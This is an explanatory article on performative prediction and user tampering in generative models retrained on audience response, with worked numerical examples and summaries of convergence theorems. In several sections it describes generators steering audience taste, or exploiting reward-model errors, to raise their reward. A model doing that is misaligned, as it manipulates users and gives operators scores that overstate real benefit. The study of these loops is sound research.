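# Performative prediction and user tampering in creative generators trained on audience response

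## What is the feedback loop, and how does writing content differ from ranking it?

A generative model that makes stories, songs, images or advertisements can learn from its audience. People click, rate, skip or keep watching, the operator records what they do, and the next version of the model trains on those records. The audience's tastes may shift with what it sees, so the model may be learning from people it has already influenced. Performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later learn from, describes this kind of loop. So does work on user tampering, which studies systems that earn more reward by changing their users. Researchers developed both theories mainly for systems that predict an outcome and for *rankers*, which choose among items that already exist. Some of the theories' assumptions fail for a *generator*, a model that produces the content itself.

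### One round of the loop

A company might use a generator to make batches of short video advertisements, which it shows to people in its app. A few people watch to the end or buy something, and most scroll past. The company logs each reaction with the advertisement that drew it. It then trains a new version of the generator on the log, so that the kinds of advertisement that did well become more likely, and replaces the old version. The new version makes the next batch, so the next log records reactions to its advertisements.

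The *audience response* is the measured reaction used as the training signal: clicks, ratings, choices between two versions, time spent. *Retraining*, technically called repeated risk minimization, means fitting the model to the responses collected under the last deployed version, deploying the result and repeating. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes retraining as the one always-available way to cope with a model's influence on its own data, and counts chatbots and AI assistants among the systems that have such influence.

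Loops like this already run at scale. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, uses for advertising on a platform with over 400 million daily users. One model predicts what a user wants as a string of codes, some for subject and some for creative style. Another turns the codes into shot-by-shot instructions, and software agents then make the video, sound and effects. Training optimizes mainly for user feedback, with video quality and the match with predicted interests as constraints.

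The data that arrive in each round depend on which version of the generator is deployed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, express this with a *distribution map*, which takes a model with parameters θ and returns D(θ), the distribution of data one would observe after deploying it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. The basic theory of performative prediction drops that assumption but still assumes that the map has no memory, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, so deploying the same model at two different times gives the same distribution. Taste can violate this assumption, since a reader ten thrillers into a series may respond to the eleventh differently from a newcomer, even though the generator has not changed. One remedy is to let D(θ) describe the audience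 once its responses to θ have settled. Another is to use extensions of the theory in which the population responds gradually.

*Taste* means how a given audience would respond to each possible work at a given time. An operator only ever observes a small part of it, because it includes responses to works the audience has never been shown. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about university politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to engage with an article on federal politics.

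### Where the two theories came from

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, as well as Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. This is because a graph of outcome against forecast is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

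Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning. In their opening example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They ask whether repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the data it produces, and how close such a model's score comes to the best achievable.

There are two ways to score well under these conditions. Let φ be the version now deployed and θ a candidate to replace it, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of θ on data D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the candidate's loss after deployment into

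Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the bracket is small when θ fits the existing data, which is called *learning*. The bracket is negative when deploying θ shifts the data so that θ performs better on them, which is called *steering*. A generator learns by writing what its present audience likes, and it steers by changing the audience, or the data the audience supplies, in a way that improves its score.

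The idea of user tampering comes from AI safety research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned about recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect reward over a sequence of actions. Such a recommender might choose items for their long-run influence on the user as well as for the user's present interests. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, and tested which training methods exploit such changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans then defined user tampering in causal terms. Their concern is narrower than that of Perdomo and colleagues, because tampering requires that the change in users raises later reward and that training can discover this. Retraining can change an audience even when the change brings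 no gain.

### What deployment can move

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats viewers' preferences, the content on offer and people's decisions to take part as separate things that a recommender can shape. The same separation works for a generator. A new version can change the mix of works on offer, who stays to respond, and how the same person responds to the same work, but only the last of these counts as a change of taste.

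The mix of music uploaded to a platform can change a lot while listening habits stay much the same. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reported in July that AI-generated tracks had passed half of daily uploads on the French streaming service Deezer without much effect on streams. This is presumably in part because Deezer excludes the AI-generated tracks it detects from its recommendations. It had excluded more than 42 million by October, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

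Departures are easier to miss because people who leave also drop out of the data. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. It classed listeners as popular-heavy or niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions went to popular or niche tracks respectively, and counted anyone inactive for 30 consecutive days as gone. Close to half of the niche-heavy listeners left, compared with a quarter of the popular-heavy ones. If each group started with 100 listeners, roughly 50 niche-heavy and 75 popular-heavy listeners would remain. The popular-heavy share would rise from 50% to 60%, raising the average response to popular tracks even if nobody's preferences changed. The paper's mathematical model holds every listener's preferences constant. In the model, the recommender fits the majority better because the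 majority supplies more data. Poorly served niche listeners then visit less often, so their share of the data shrinks further. Above a certain majority share, the niche group disappears altogether.

Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction in statistical terms. They call a change in who uses the system *covariate shift* and a change in a given user's interests *concept shift*. In their example, a media outlet's inflammatory content attracts readers with extreme views and drives moderate ones away. This can look like better performance in the outlet's own figures.

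To isolate a change in taste, an experimenter has to hold the works and the kind of people constant. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with newspaper-style comics from five series. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to different sequences of comics and asked them to rate their enjoyment of each comic from 1 to 9. Two of the sequences contained the same number of comics from each series in a different order. For one series, the mean score differed by 0.57 points between these two sequences (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), in sessions that took under 30 minutes. The effect is modest, and it may be closer to boredom or warming up than to a lasting change in what people like. But it rules out the assumption that a person's response to a given kind of work is constant.

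Pooled response data mix these effects together. Suppose the average rating of sensational stories rises from 5 to 6 after a new version goes out. The new version may write better sensational stories, readers who disliked them may have left, or the remaining readers may have come to like them more. We can't tell from the average which of these happened, or in what combination, but retraining on it pushes the next version towards sensational stories in every case.

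### How a generator differs from a ranker

A ranker works from a catalogue that other people filled. Cheng and colleagues present this as a limitation, because when a user's interests fall outside the catalogue, the system can only return the best available item in it. The catalogue also limits the ranker's influence, since the ranker cannot lead an audience towards a kind of story that nobody has written. A generator can write new stories, so if response keeps rising as stories become more lurid or more flattering to the reader, the supply of existing stories doesn't limit how far it can go. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) lists hard-to-predict outputs and new ways of manipulating users' preferences among the risks of such systems. Real systems combine ranking and generation. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes the boundary between selecting and creating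 as blurring, and at Kuaishou a recommendation model picks the codes from which the agents make a video.

The generator's output also determines which works receive data. Rankers have a milder form of this problem, called exposure bias, because users can give feedback only on items that the system has recommended to them. But a neglected item stays in the catalogue, where an engineer can later show it to a few people, while a story that the generator has stopped writing may not exist anywhere. Hardt proves that when a model can fit each item separately, the retrained prediction for an item does not depend on how often deployment causes that item to appear, so a shift in the mix of items is harmless by itself. But the proof requires every item to remain in the data. A generator that narrows its output to one style breaks this condition, and its next training set holds no direct evidence about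 the styles it dropped.

Content can also change its audience within a single long work. In a toy model from Dean and colleagues, a viewer's attention after each video equals half its previous level plus the quality of the video just seen, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. With a steady run of videos of quality 1, attention settles at 2 and each video earns 2 units of watch time. If one video of quality 2 is inserted, the ordinary video after it earns 3. The same arithmetic can describe a novel, with chapters in place of videos. A ranker can only arrange finished items, while a generator also controls what is inside them. It can therefore use an early chapter to prepare the reader for a later one, and a single rating at the end doesn't show where the reader changed. Order made a difference to the comics within half an hour, and most novels take much longer than that to read.

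Generators and rankers also differ in how much new content they can supply. When a ranker begins to favour some kind of work, the supply grows only as human creators notice and make more of it. The research that Dean and colleagues survey models these creators as competitors for recommendations. A generator can supply any amount of whatever earned reward as soon as its next version is released. Deezer's figures suggest that a large supply of generated music does not necessarily reach many listeners when a separate recommender selects what they hear. There is no such filter when generated works go straight to the user.

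### The style-dial example

The style-dial example reduces the loop to a single setting. A generator chooses a level of sensationalism x between 0 and 1 for an audience whose preferred level is m. The audience response is

u = −(x − m)² + bm.

The squared term means that people like content near their preferred level, with a penalty that grows faster the further the content is from that level. The term bm means that audiences who prefer more sensational material respond more overall. It raises a given audience's response to every work equally, so it doesn't affect which work that audience likes best.

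Before any exposure the preferred level is m0. Exposure to content at level x moves it to

m(x) = (1 − a)m0 + ax,

which means that taste travels a fraction a of the way from where it began to what the generator shows. The values throughout are m0 = 0.3, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so m(x) = 0.15 + 0.5x. They are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to a real audience. The formula for m(x) plays the part of the distribution map: it determines which audience supplies the data once the generator has settled on x. Nobody leaves in this example, so any change in the response to a given work is a change of taste.

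Suppose a story is at x = 0.5. An audience that has seen nothing yet has m = 0.3, and its response is −0.04 + 0.06 = 0.02. After exposure at that level, m is 0.4, and the same audience's response to the same story is −0.01 + 0.08 = 0.07. Of the 0.05 gain, 0.03 comes from the audience's taste being closer to the story and 0.02 from the audience being more responsive overall.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built a real dial of roughly this sort in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", from cold and formal to warm and personal. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one fixed setting every weekday for four weeks. Moderate warmth appealed most, as we would expect if people prefer a level between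 the extremes. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. The model had not changed, and 89% of participants completed the study, so dropouts probably explain little of the change in ratings.

The gap closed because ratings of the cold versions rose by about 0.19 points a session while ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17. The style-dial formula predicts the rise for people who adapt to what they get. It cannot produce the fall with a positive a, but a negative a would move the preferred level away from x. People can tire of a style as well as come to like it, and the models that Dean and colleagues review include both preferences that shift towards the recommended content and preferences that shift away from it.

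## Where does repeated retraining settle, and is response highest there?

Retraining can come to rest at a generator that fits the audience it has produced. A different generator may still earn a higher response, because it would produce a different audience. Perdomo and colleagues separate these two outcomes with a quantity they call *performative risk*, the average loss of a model on the data that follow from deploying it:

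PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if no θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) than θ_PS itself. Retraining on the data that θ_PS induces therefore returns the same model. A model θ_PO is *performatively optimal* if no θ has a lower PR(θ), which measures each model's risk on the data that model induces. For a generator, the loss is the negative of the audience response, so the optimal generator gets the highest response once the audience has adapted to it. It may not be the best one for the audience.

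Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, match a stable point to what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's. They match an optimal point to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first and allows for the other's reaction.

An operator can check stability by fitting a new model to the latest responses and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. The same data can't establish optimality, because they don't show how the audience would react after a few months with a different version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the deployed model, even if a much better one exists.

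### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point under three conditions, each with its own constant.

- *Smoothness* (β) limits how much the training signal changes when the data change. If a data point moves by 1 unit, the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the correction, changes by at most β. The same constant limits how fast the gradient changes with the model.
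- *Strong convexity* (γ) requires the loss to curve upwards in the model's parameters at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. Each data set then has a single best model, and a small change in the data cannot move it far.
- *Limited sensitivity* (ε) requires that two models a distance 1 apart induce data distributions at most ε apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance: the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, by the cheapest route.

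If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most ρ = εβ/γ.

If two deployed versions are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients computed on those data differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the models that best fit the two datasets are at most βεd/γ, or ρd, apart. These models are the next versions deployed, so when ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two versions closer together. Retraining leaves the stable point unchanged, and any other version therefore moves closer to it each round.

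A further theorem shows that every stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimal point, where L_z is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by 1 unit. The two are close if the audience barely reacts to the model (small ε), if the loss depends little on the data (small L_z), or if the loss is sharply curved (large γ).

### Retraining the style dial

In the style-dial example, the data reduce to one number, the audience's preferred level m. The loss is (x − m)² − bm. Its gradient with respect to x is 2(x − m), which changes by 2 for each unit of x or m, so β and γ are both 2. Moving the dial by 1 moves taste by a, so ε = a = 0.5, and ρ is also 0.5.

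Retraining treats the current taste m as fixed, and the best x is then m, so the next setting is 0.15 + 0.5x. Starting from x = 0.9, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Setting x | Response predicted from the last data | Taste after exposure | Response measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.45 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.090 | 0.375 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.338 | 0.066 |
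| Limit | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.3 | 0.060 |

The distance from 0.3 halves each round, as the theorem implies, and the generator ends at the taste the audience had before any exposure. This fits Hardt's thesis that retraining moves toward the stable signal, though tastes with memory can settle elsewhere.

Measured response rises for two rounds and then falls, even though retraining selects the best setting for the current audience each round. Each prediction is too high because the audience's taste drifts back towards 0.3 after deployment, and audiences with less sensational tastes respond less overall.

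To find the optimum, we have to let taste move with x. Substituting m(x) into the response gives

u(x) = −(1 − a)²(x − m0)² + b[(1 − a)m0 + ax],

which is highest at

x = m0 + ab / (2(1 − a)²) = 0.5.

This is the level used earlier to introduce the style dial. Response there is 0.07 once taste has adapted, compared with 0.06 at the stable point. Suppose the operator replaces the stable generator with the optimal one. While taste is still at 0.3, response drops from 0.06 to 0.02, a learning loss of 0.04 because the new generator fits current taste less well. As taste moves to 0.4, response rises to 0.07, a steering gain of 0.05, which leaves the operator with a net gain of 0.01.

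Retraining would undo this. At x = 0.5 the audience's taste is 0.4, and the data correctly show that this audience would give a story at 0.4 a response of 0.08, so the next version moves to 0.4. Taste then falls to 0.35, and the measured response is 0.0675, lower than at x = 0.5. Further rounds of retraining lower it to 0.06.

As long as the optimum lies within the dial's range, response there is higher than at the stable point by a²b²/(4(1 − a)²). The two points coincide if taste cannot move (a = 0) or if all tastes are equally rewarding (b = 0). The gap grows quickly as the audience becomes more impressionable. If a is 0.8, the optimum is the maximum setting, x = 1, which moves taste to 0.86 and gives a response of 0.152. The stable point is still at 0.3, with a response of 0.06.

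The bound on the distance between the two points is not much help in this example. L_z is 1.9 over all settings of the dial, so the bound is 0.95, almost the dial's full width, while the actual distance is 0.2. With a = 0.05, the bound falls to about 0.08 and the actual distance to 0.006. The bound therefore guarantees a small distance mainly when the audience hardly moves, and an operator has little to worry about in that case.

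A model can also score better by making its audience easier to predict. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome and is scored by squared error. Even the correct probability leaves some error, and this error is largest when yes and no are equally likely. Suppose that 70% of people would say yes if left alone, and that the true share after deployment is a weighted average of that 70% and the prediction, with a weight of 0.3 on the prediction. By the paper's formulas, plain refitting correctly predicts 70%, with an average error of 0.210. The optimal model predicts 85%, which raises the true share to 74.5%. Its prediction is more than ten points too high, but the average error falls to 0.201 because the outcome has become more certain. Many generators are trained against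 a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts the audience response. An operator who chose the reward model by its error after deployment would give it a similar incentive to make responses more predictable.

### Audiences that tire of what they see

If a is negative, exposure pushes taste away from what the generator shows. With a = −0.5, taste becomes 0.45 − 0.5x. Retraining from 0.9 gives 0, 0.45, 0.225 and 0.3375. These values alternate around the stable point, 0.3, and each is half as far from it as the one before. The optimum is now slightly below the stable point, at 0.278. Showing a little less sensationalism than people want keeps their taste for it higher, but this raises the response by only about 0.001.

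With a = −1.2, ρ is 1.2 and the theorem no longer applies. Taste becomes 0.66 − 1.2x. At x = 0.9 the audience is so tired of sensationalism that its preferred level is −0.42, which is below the dial's minimum, so retraining sets the dial to 0. Once the audience has adjusted to that setting, its preferred level is 0.66, and retraining sets the dial there. This lowers the preferred level to −0.13, so retraining returns the dial to 0 and the cycle repeats. The setting x = 0.3 is still stable in that a generator placed exactly there would stay, but any small error grows by a fifth each round until the generator enters the cycle.

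The cycle lowers the measured response to about −0.30 at x = 0 and −0.65 at x = 0.66, compared with 0.06 at the stable point. The operator might not find the cause quickly, because each new version is the best possible fit to the latest data, and an outside trend that keeps reversing would look much the same.

Smaller changes help in this case. If each new version moves only halfway from the old setting to the audience's preferred level, the settings are 0.9, 0.24, 0.306, 0.299. Training on the whole log instead of only the latest responses also works, because the average of past tastes changes less and less. The settings are then 0.9, 0, 0.12, 0.252, 0.278, 0.288 and so on towards 0.3.

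A general result supports using the whole log. A training method has *no regret* if, over a long run, its versions do as well on average as the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that if an operator picks at random among all the versions such a method has produced, the resulting mixture is stable however the audience reacts, meaning that no fixed model would do better on the data the mixture generates. This holds even when the audience reacts abruptly, as in an example from Perdomo and colleagues where the outcome flips when the model's parameter crosses ½ and plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

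The result assumes that each version of the generator in the mixture receives data shaped by that version alone. This assumption fails if one person sees stories from several versions in the same week, because their taste responds to the combination.

Retraining may also take too many deployments to settle. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may be able to replace its model only a few dozen times a year. On the style dial, getting from 0.9 to within 0.01 of the stable point takes 6 rounds if ρ is 0.5, but 80 if it is 0.95. Over 80 rounds, the audience may change for other reasons. Their method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision, which is feasible for a handful of style settings but not for every weight in a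 large neural network. The method produces a mixture of models, and when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters over that mixture gives a single stable model.

Without mixtures, strong reactions can make a stable point very hard to find even where one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, the problem is as hard in the worst case as finding Nash equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows an efficient method. It remains this hard when the loss is a squared distance and the data shift is a linear function plus a constant, as in the style dial example with b = 0 but with many dials. With only one dial, the stable point is easy to find because it is where two lines cross. The difficulty arises when there are many style settings and each can affect how the audience responds to the others.

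### Why the theorem does not carry over directly to generators

Response to the style dial is curved, because it falls with the square of the distance from taste. A real generator instead assigns a probability p(y) to every possible work y, and its expected reward is the sum of p(y)r(y), where r(y) is the response to y. For fixed responses, this sum is linear in the probabilities, so spreading probability over several works earns no more than putting all of it on the best one. The best-scoring generator therefore makes a single kind of work. If it is given the user's identity, it can make a different kind for each user, but still only one per user.

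Strong convexity therefore fails, and without it retraining may not converge even when the audience reacts only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with a linear loss in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity ε is.

The same thing happens to a generator that makes thrillers and comedies for people who tire of both. Suppose each genre gets a response of 0.5 minus 0.2 times its share of the output. At 90% thrillers, a thriller gets 0.32 and a comedy 0.48, so the next version makes only comedies. Comedies then get 0.3 and thrillers 0.5, so the version after that makes only thrillers. The cycle continues at a response of 0.3, while an even split would get 0.4. Replacing 0.2 with a tiny number would narrow this gap but would not stop the cycle.

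Retraining a linear objective can also settle at a very poor result. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* uses the example of a retailer whose model sets a price. Suppose the price can be anything from 0 to 10, and demand is 10 minus the price. Revenue peaks at 25, when the price is 5. But retraining treats demand as fixed, and for any fixed positive demand a higher price earns more, so retraining raises the price to 10. Nobody buys at that price, so revenue is zero. With zero demand in the data, every price looks equally good, so the price of 10 is stable. An advertising generator that chose how many product mentions to put in a video could make the same mistake if it treated viewers' patience as fixed.

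When audience taste moves towards the generator's output, training only on works the audience picks can end with any one work taking over, if it starts far enough ahead. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove this for a model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*.

### Restoring the missing curvature

The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from a base model. It is already standard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a generator against a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the objective as

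expected reward − λ × KL(generator, base model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed reward, the best generator gives each work a probability proportional to the base model's probability times exp(r(y)/λ). A slightly higher response therefore makes a work slightly more likely, whereas without the penalty the generator would produce only the work with the highest response.

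Suppose that the base model makes equal numbers of thrillers and comedies, and λ is 0.2. If the generator starts at 90% thrillers, successive rounds of retraining change that share to 31%, 59%, 45% and 52%, and it converges to 50%. It converges only if λ is above 0.1. With a weaker penalty, the generator goes back to swinging between the genres.

The penalty also affects where retraining settles. We can add λ(x − x_base)² to the style dial's loss, with a = 0.5 and λ = 1. If the base model's level, x_base, is 0.8, retraining settles at 0.63 and taste at 0.47. If x_base is 0, retraining settles at 0.1 and taste at 0.2. Without the penalty, both would settle at 0.3. So the base model's style partly determines what the audience comes to like. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that adding regularization until ρ drops below 1 can remove the equilibria that mattered in the original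 problem.

The KL penalty makes the objective strongly convex in the output probabilities, but not in the weights of the neural network that produces them. The convergence argument assumes that the operator finds the best output distribution every round, and real training only approximates this.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, work out the formal version for systems that act over many steps. A policy chooses actions in a sequence of states, as a generator might choose the next chapter given what a reader has read so far. Deploying the policy can change both the rewards and the way one state leads to the next. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Total reward is linear in these frequencies. Stable policies always exist if the environment reacts smoothly enough, but nothing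 guarantees that retraining reaches one. Adding a quadratic penalty of strength λ makes retraining converge when λ exceeds

12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − g)⁴,

where S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of rewards and transitions to the policy, and g is the discount factor. At g = 0.9, the last term multiplies the required penalty by 10,000. The condition is sufficient and probably far from necessary, but it suggests that long horizons make convergence harder to guarantee.

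One of their examples has a single state and two actions. If the policy takes action A a fraction q of the time, A earns ½ − kq and B earns ½ + kq, for a small positive k. Always taking B is stable and earns ½ per step, but taking A a quarter of the time earns an average of ½ + k/8. A could be slow chapters and B exciting ones. The slow chapters make the exciting ones work better but score worse themselves, so retraining cuts them and lowers the total.

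Mandal and Radanovic later extended the method to problems with very many states in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024). They show that, with a suitable penalty, the stable policy is also approximately stable for the original objective, with an error that goes to zero as the environment's reaction to the policy goes to zero. But Chen and Huang, in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), point out that earlier algorithms all target stable policies, which can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount however long training runs. Their algorithm tries small variations of the policy, measures the value of each in the environment it produces, and adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the value. They prove that it reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time if a penalty favouring varied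 behaviour is strong enough to outweigh the environment's reaction.

### Which procedures lead to which point

A training method that refits the generator to the latest responses as if they were fixed can settle only at a stable point. Such methods include fine-tuning on the works that did best last month and ordinary RLHF repeated in rounds. Gauthier and colleagues make this explicit for RLHF by splitting the full gradient of the generator's objective into two terms. Standard training keeps the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, and drops the steering term, which accounts for how the generator's outputs will change the next reward model.

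In this analysis, the steering acts on the reward model, while people's true preferences stay fixed. Ignoring the steering can cause further harm because the generator exploits errors in the reward model, and feedback on its outputs then reinforces those errors. A generator can therefore stop changing because its reward model has a persistent blind spot, even if it doesn't fit its audience well.

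To reach the optimum, the operator needs to know how the audience reacts to versions other than the current one. The operator can deploy many versions, measure the response to each, and keep the best or move towards it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe several such methods, some based on small local variations and others on *bandit* algorithms, which balance trying new options against using the best one so far. Local search can get stuck short of the optimum, because performative risk may have several low points even when the loss on any fixed data set has just one. Selecting among versions also creates an incentive to steer the audience, even if nobody intended to.

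Another way is to model how the audience reacts and include that model in the gradient, which ICLR Blogposts call performative gradient descent. The result is then only as good as the audience model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) lists this dependence as a drawback of aiming for the optimum, and treats stability as a meaningful target for language models that retrain on data they have influenced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) regards the optimum as typically more desirable than a stable point, because its risk is lowest, but usually much harder to find. That ranking takes the operator's score as the goal, and a score that rises because people's tastes have changed does not show that the optimum is desirable.

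A search for the best setting can end at different points depending on how long each test runs. Suppose an operator whose style dial is at the stable setting, 0.3, tries 0.5 on some of the audience. If the test is too short for taste to move, 0.5 scores 0.02 and loses to 0.3, which scores 0.06. If the test is long enough for taste to adapt, 0.5 scores 0.07 and wins. Short tests therefore lead to the same setting as retraining, while long ones lead to the optimum.

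Tsoy and colleagues find a similar split. The best prediction steers the audience if the audience has time to adapt before the measurement, but matches the current average if the measurement comes first and only one round counts. If the score covers two rounds, the best first-round prediction also steers, because the shifted outcomes make the second round easier to predict.

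## When does retraining follow tastes that the generator did not create?

On the style dial, retraining returned the generator to the taste its audience had before any exposure. Hardt proves that something similar happens in many other loops, even when the model influences its data too strongly for the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues to apply. The proof assumes that part of the audience response, called the *stable signal*, does not depend on which model the operator has deployed.

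### A score that raises its own response

Hardt's basic model concerns a system that gives each work a score, which is the response it predicts. The average response that the work then receives is

response = s + c × current score,

where s is the stable signal and c is the feedback strength. In Hardt's example the response is the time people spend watching a video, and s might reflect the video's quality. The score affects watch time because the platform displays high-scoring videos more prominently. A negative c would mean that a high score lowers the response, for instance because people tire of videos they see everywhere.

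In each round of retraining, the operator picks the new score f that minimizes the average of

(f − response)² + d f²

over the latest data. The penalty d is zero or positive, and it discourages large scores. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero shows that the best f is the average response divided by 1 + d, so

new score = (s + c × current score) / (1 + d).

Retraining leaves a score unchanged if (1 + d)f = s + cf, which means that

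f = s / (1 + d − c).

Each round multiplies a score's distance from this value by c/(1 + d). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point when c lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d.

Suppose that thrillers have a signal of 0.5 and comedies 0.4, that c is 0.5 for both, and that there is no penalty. The first model overrates comedies, scoring them 2 and thrillers 0. Over the next four rounds, thrillers score 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, while comedies score 1.4, 1.1, 0.95 and 0.875. Thrillers take the lead in the fourth round, and the scores approach 1.0 and 0.8. Both limits are twice the signal, so they overstate how much people would respond without the feedback but keep the genres in the right order. In Hardt's terms, retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its absolute size.

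Retraining can follow a weak signal of quality, but it does so slowly. Hardt gives the example of a click that depends 90% on the model's display ranking and 10% on item quality. With c at 0.9, retraining still settles on quality, but it takes 44 rounds to shrink an initial error to 1% of its size. If a platform can replace its model only a few dozen times a year, as Farina and Perdomo suggest, those 44 rounds could take more than a year.

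Once c is above 1, the penalty is essential. With c = 1.5 and d = 0, scores grow without limit and an early mistake can last forever. If comedies start more than 0.2 ahead of thrillers, their lead widens every round. There is still a stable point, at −1.0 for thrillers and −0.8 for comedies, but it puts the genres in the wrong order and retraining moves the scores away from it. With d = 1, retraining brings the scores to 1.0 for thrillers and 0.8 for comedies from any start. Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits the model's influence on its own data.

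Hardt also analyses *normalization*, which rescales the whole list of scores to a fixed length after each round. If every work has the same positive c, normalization recovers the direction of the signal however large c is, unless the first scores point in exactly the opposite direction. The argument also applies to yes-or-no responses such as clicks, if the signal and the feedback are additive on the log-odds scale and the operator fits the scores with the standard logistic loss. In the basic model, three successive versions are enough to estimate c.

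### When some genres gain more from feedback

The ranking can change if feedback is stronger for some works than for others. Suppose c is 0.2 for thrillers and 0.5 for comedies, perhaps because people recommend comedies to friends once they notice them. The signals are still 0.5 for thrillers and 0.4 for comedies. Without a penalty, thrillers settle at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and comedies at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Retraining converges, but comedies now rank first because they benefit more from promotion.

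With d = 2, the scores are 0.5/2.8 ≈ 0.179 and 0.4/2.5 = 0.160, and thrillers are ahead again. Any d above 0.7 gives the right order in this case. The penalty shrinks the scores, so the feedback multiplies smaller numbers. However, the penalty needed depends on how close the signals are. If the signal for comedies were 0.49, d would have to exceed 14.2, and an operator who doesn't know the signals can't tell how large d must be.

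The penalty also helps only if the response depends on the size of the score. If a platform puts the highest-scoring video at the top of the page, dividing every score by three changes nothing that viewers see. Normalization doesn't fix the order either. In this example, the scores settle at about 0.62 for thrillers and 0.79 for comedies.

Farina and Perdomo note that Hardt's result depends on a specific decomposition of the data into parts that do and do not depend on the model. They also stress that real responses often jump at a threshold. Suppose a platform puts a series on its front page if its score is at least 0.6, which adds 0.5 to the series' stable signal of 0.4. A series that starts with a score of 0.7 gets a response of 0.9 and stays on the front page. An identical series that starts at 0.5 gets a response of 0.4 and never reaches the front page. The two series end up in different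 places only because their initial scores differed.

One work can also affect how the audience responds to another. Hardt's general version allows this, but a genre's final score then depends on the signals of other genres, not only its own. Because scores can take any value, the fixed point is still easy to calculate by solving a set of linear equations. The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues applies to settings with limits, such as style dials that stop at 0 and 1.

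### From scores to finished works

A ranker can sort its catalogue by score, but a generator must turn scores into a probability of writing each work. Because the KL penalty weights each work by exp(score/λ), the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

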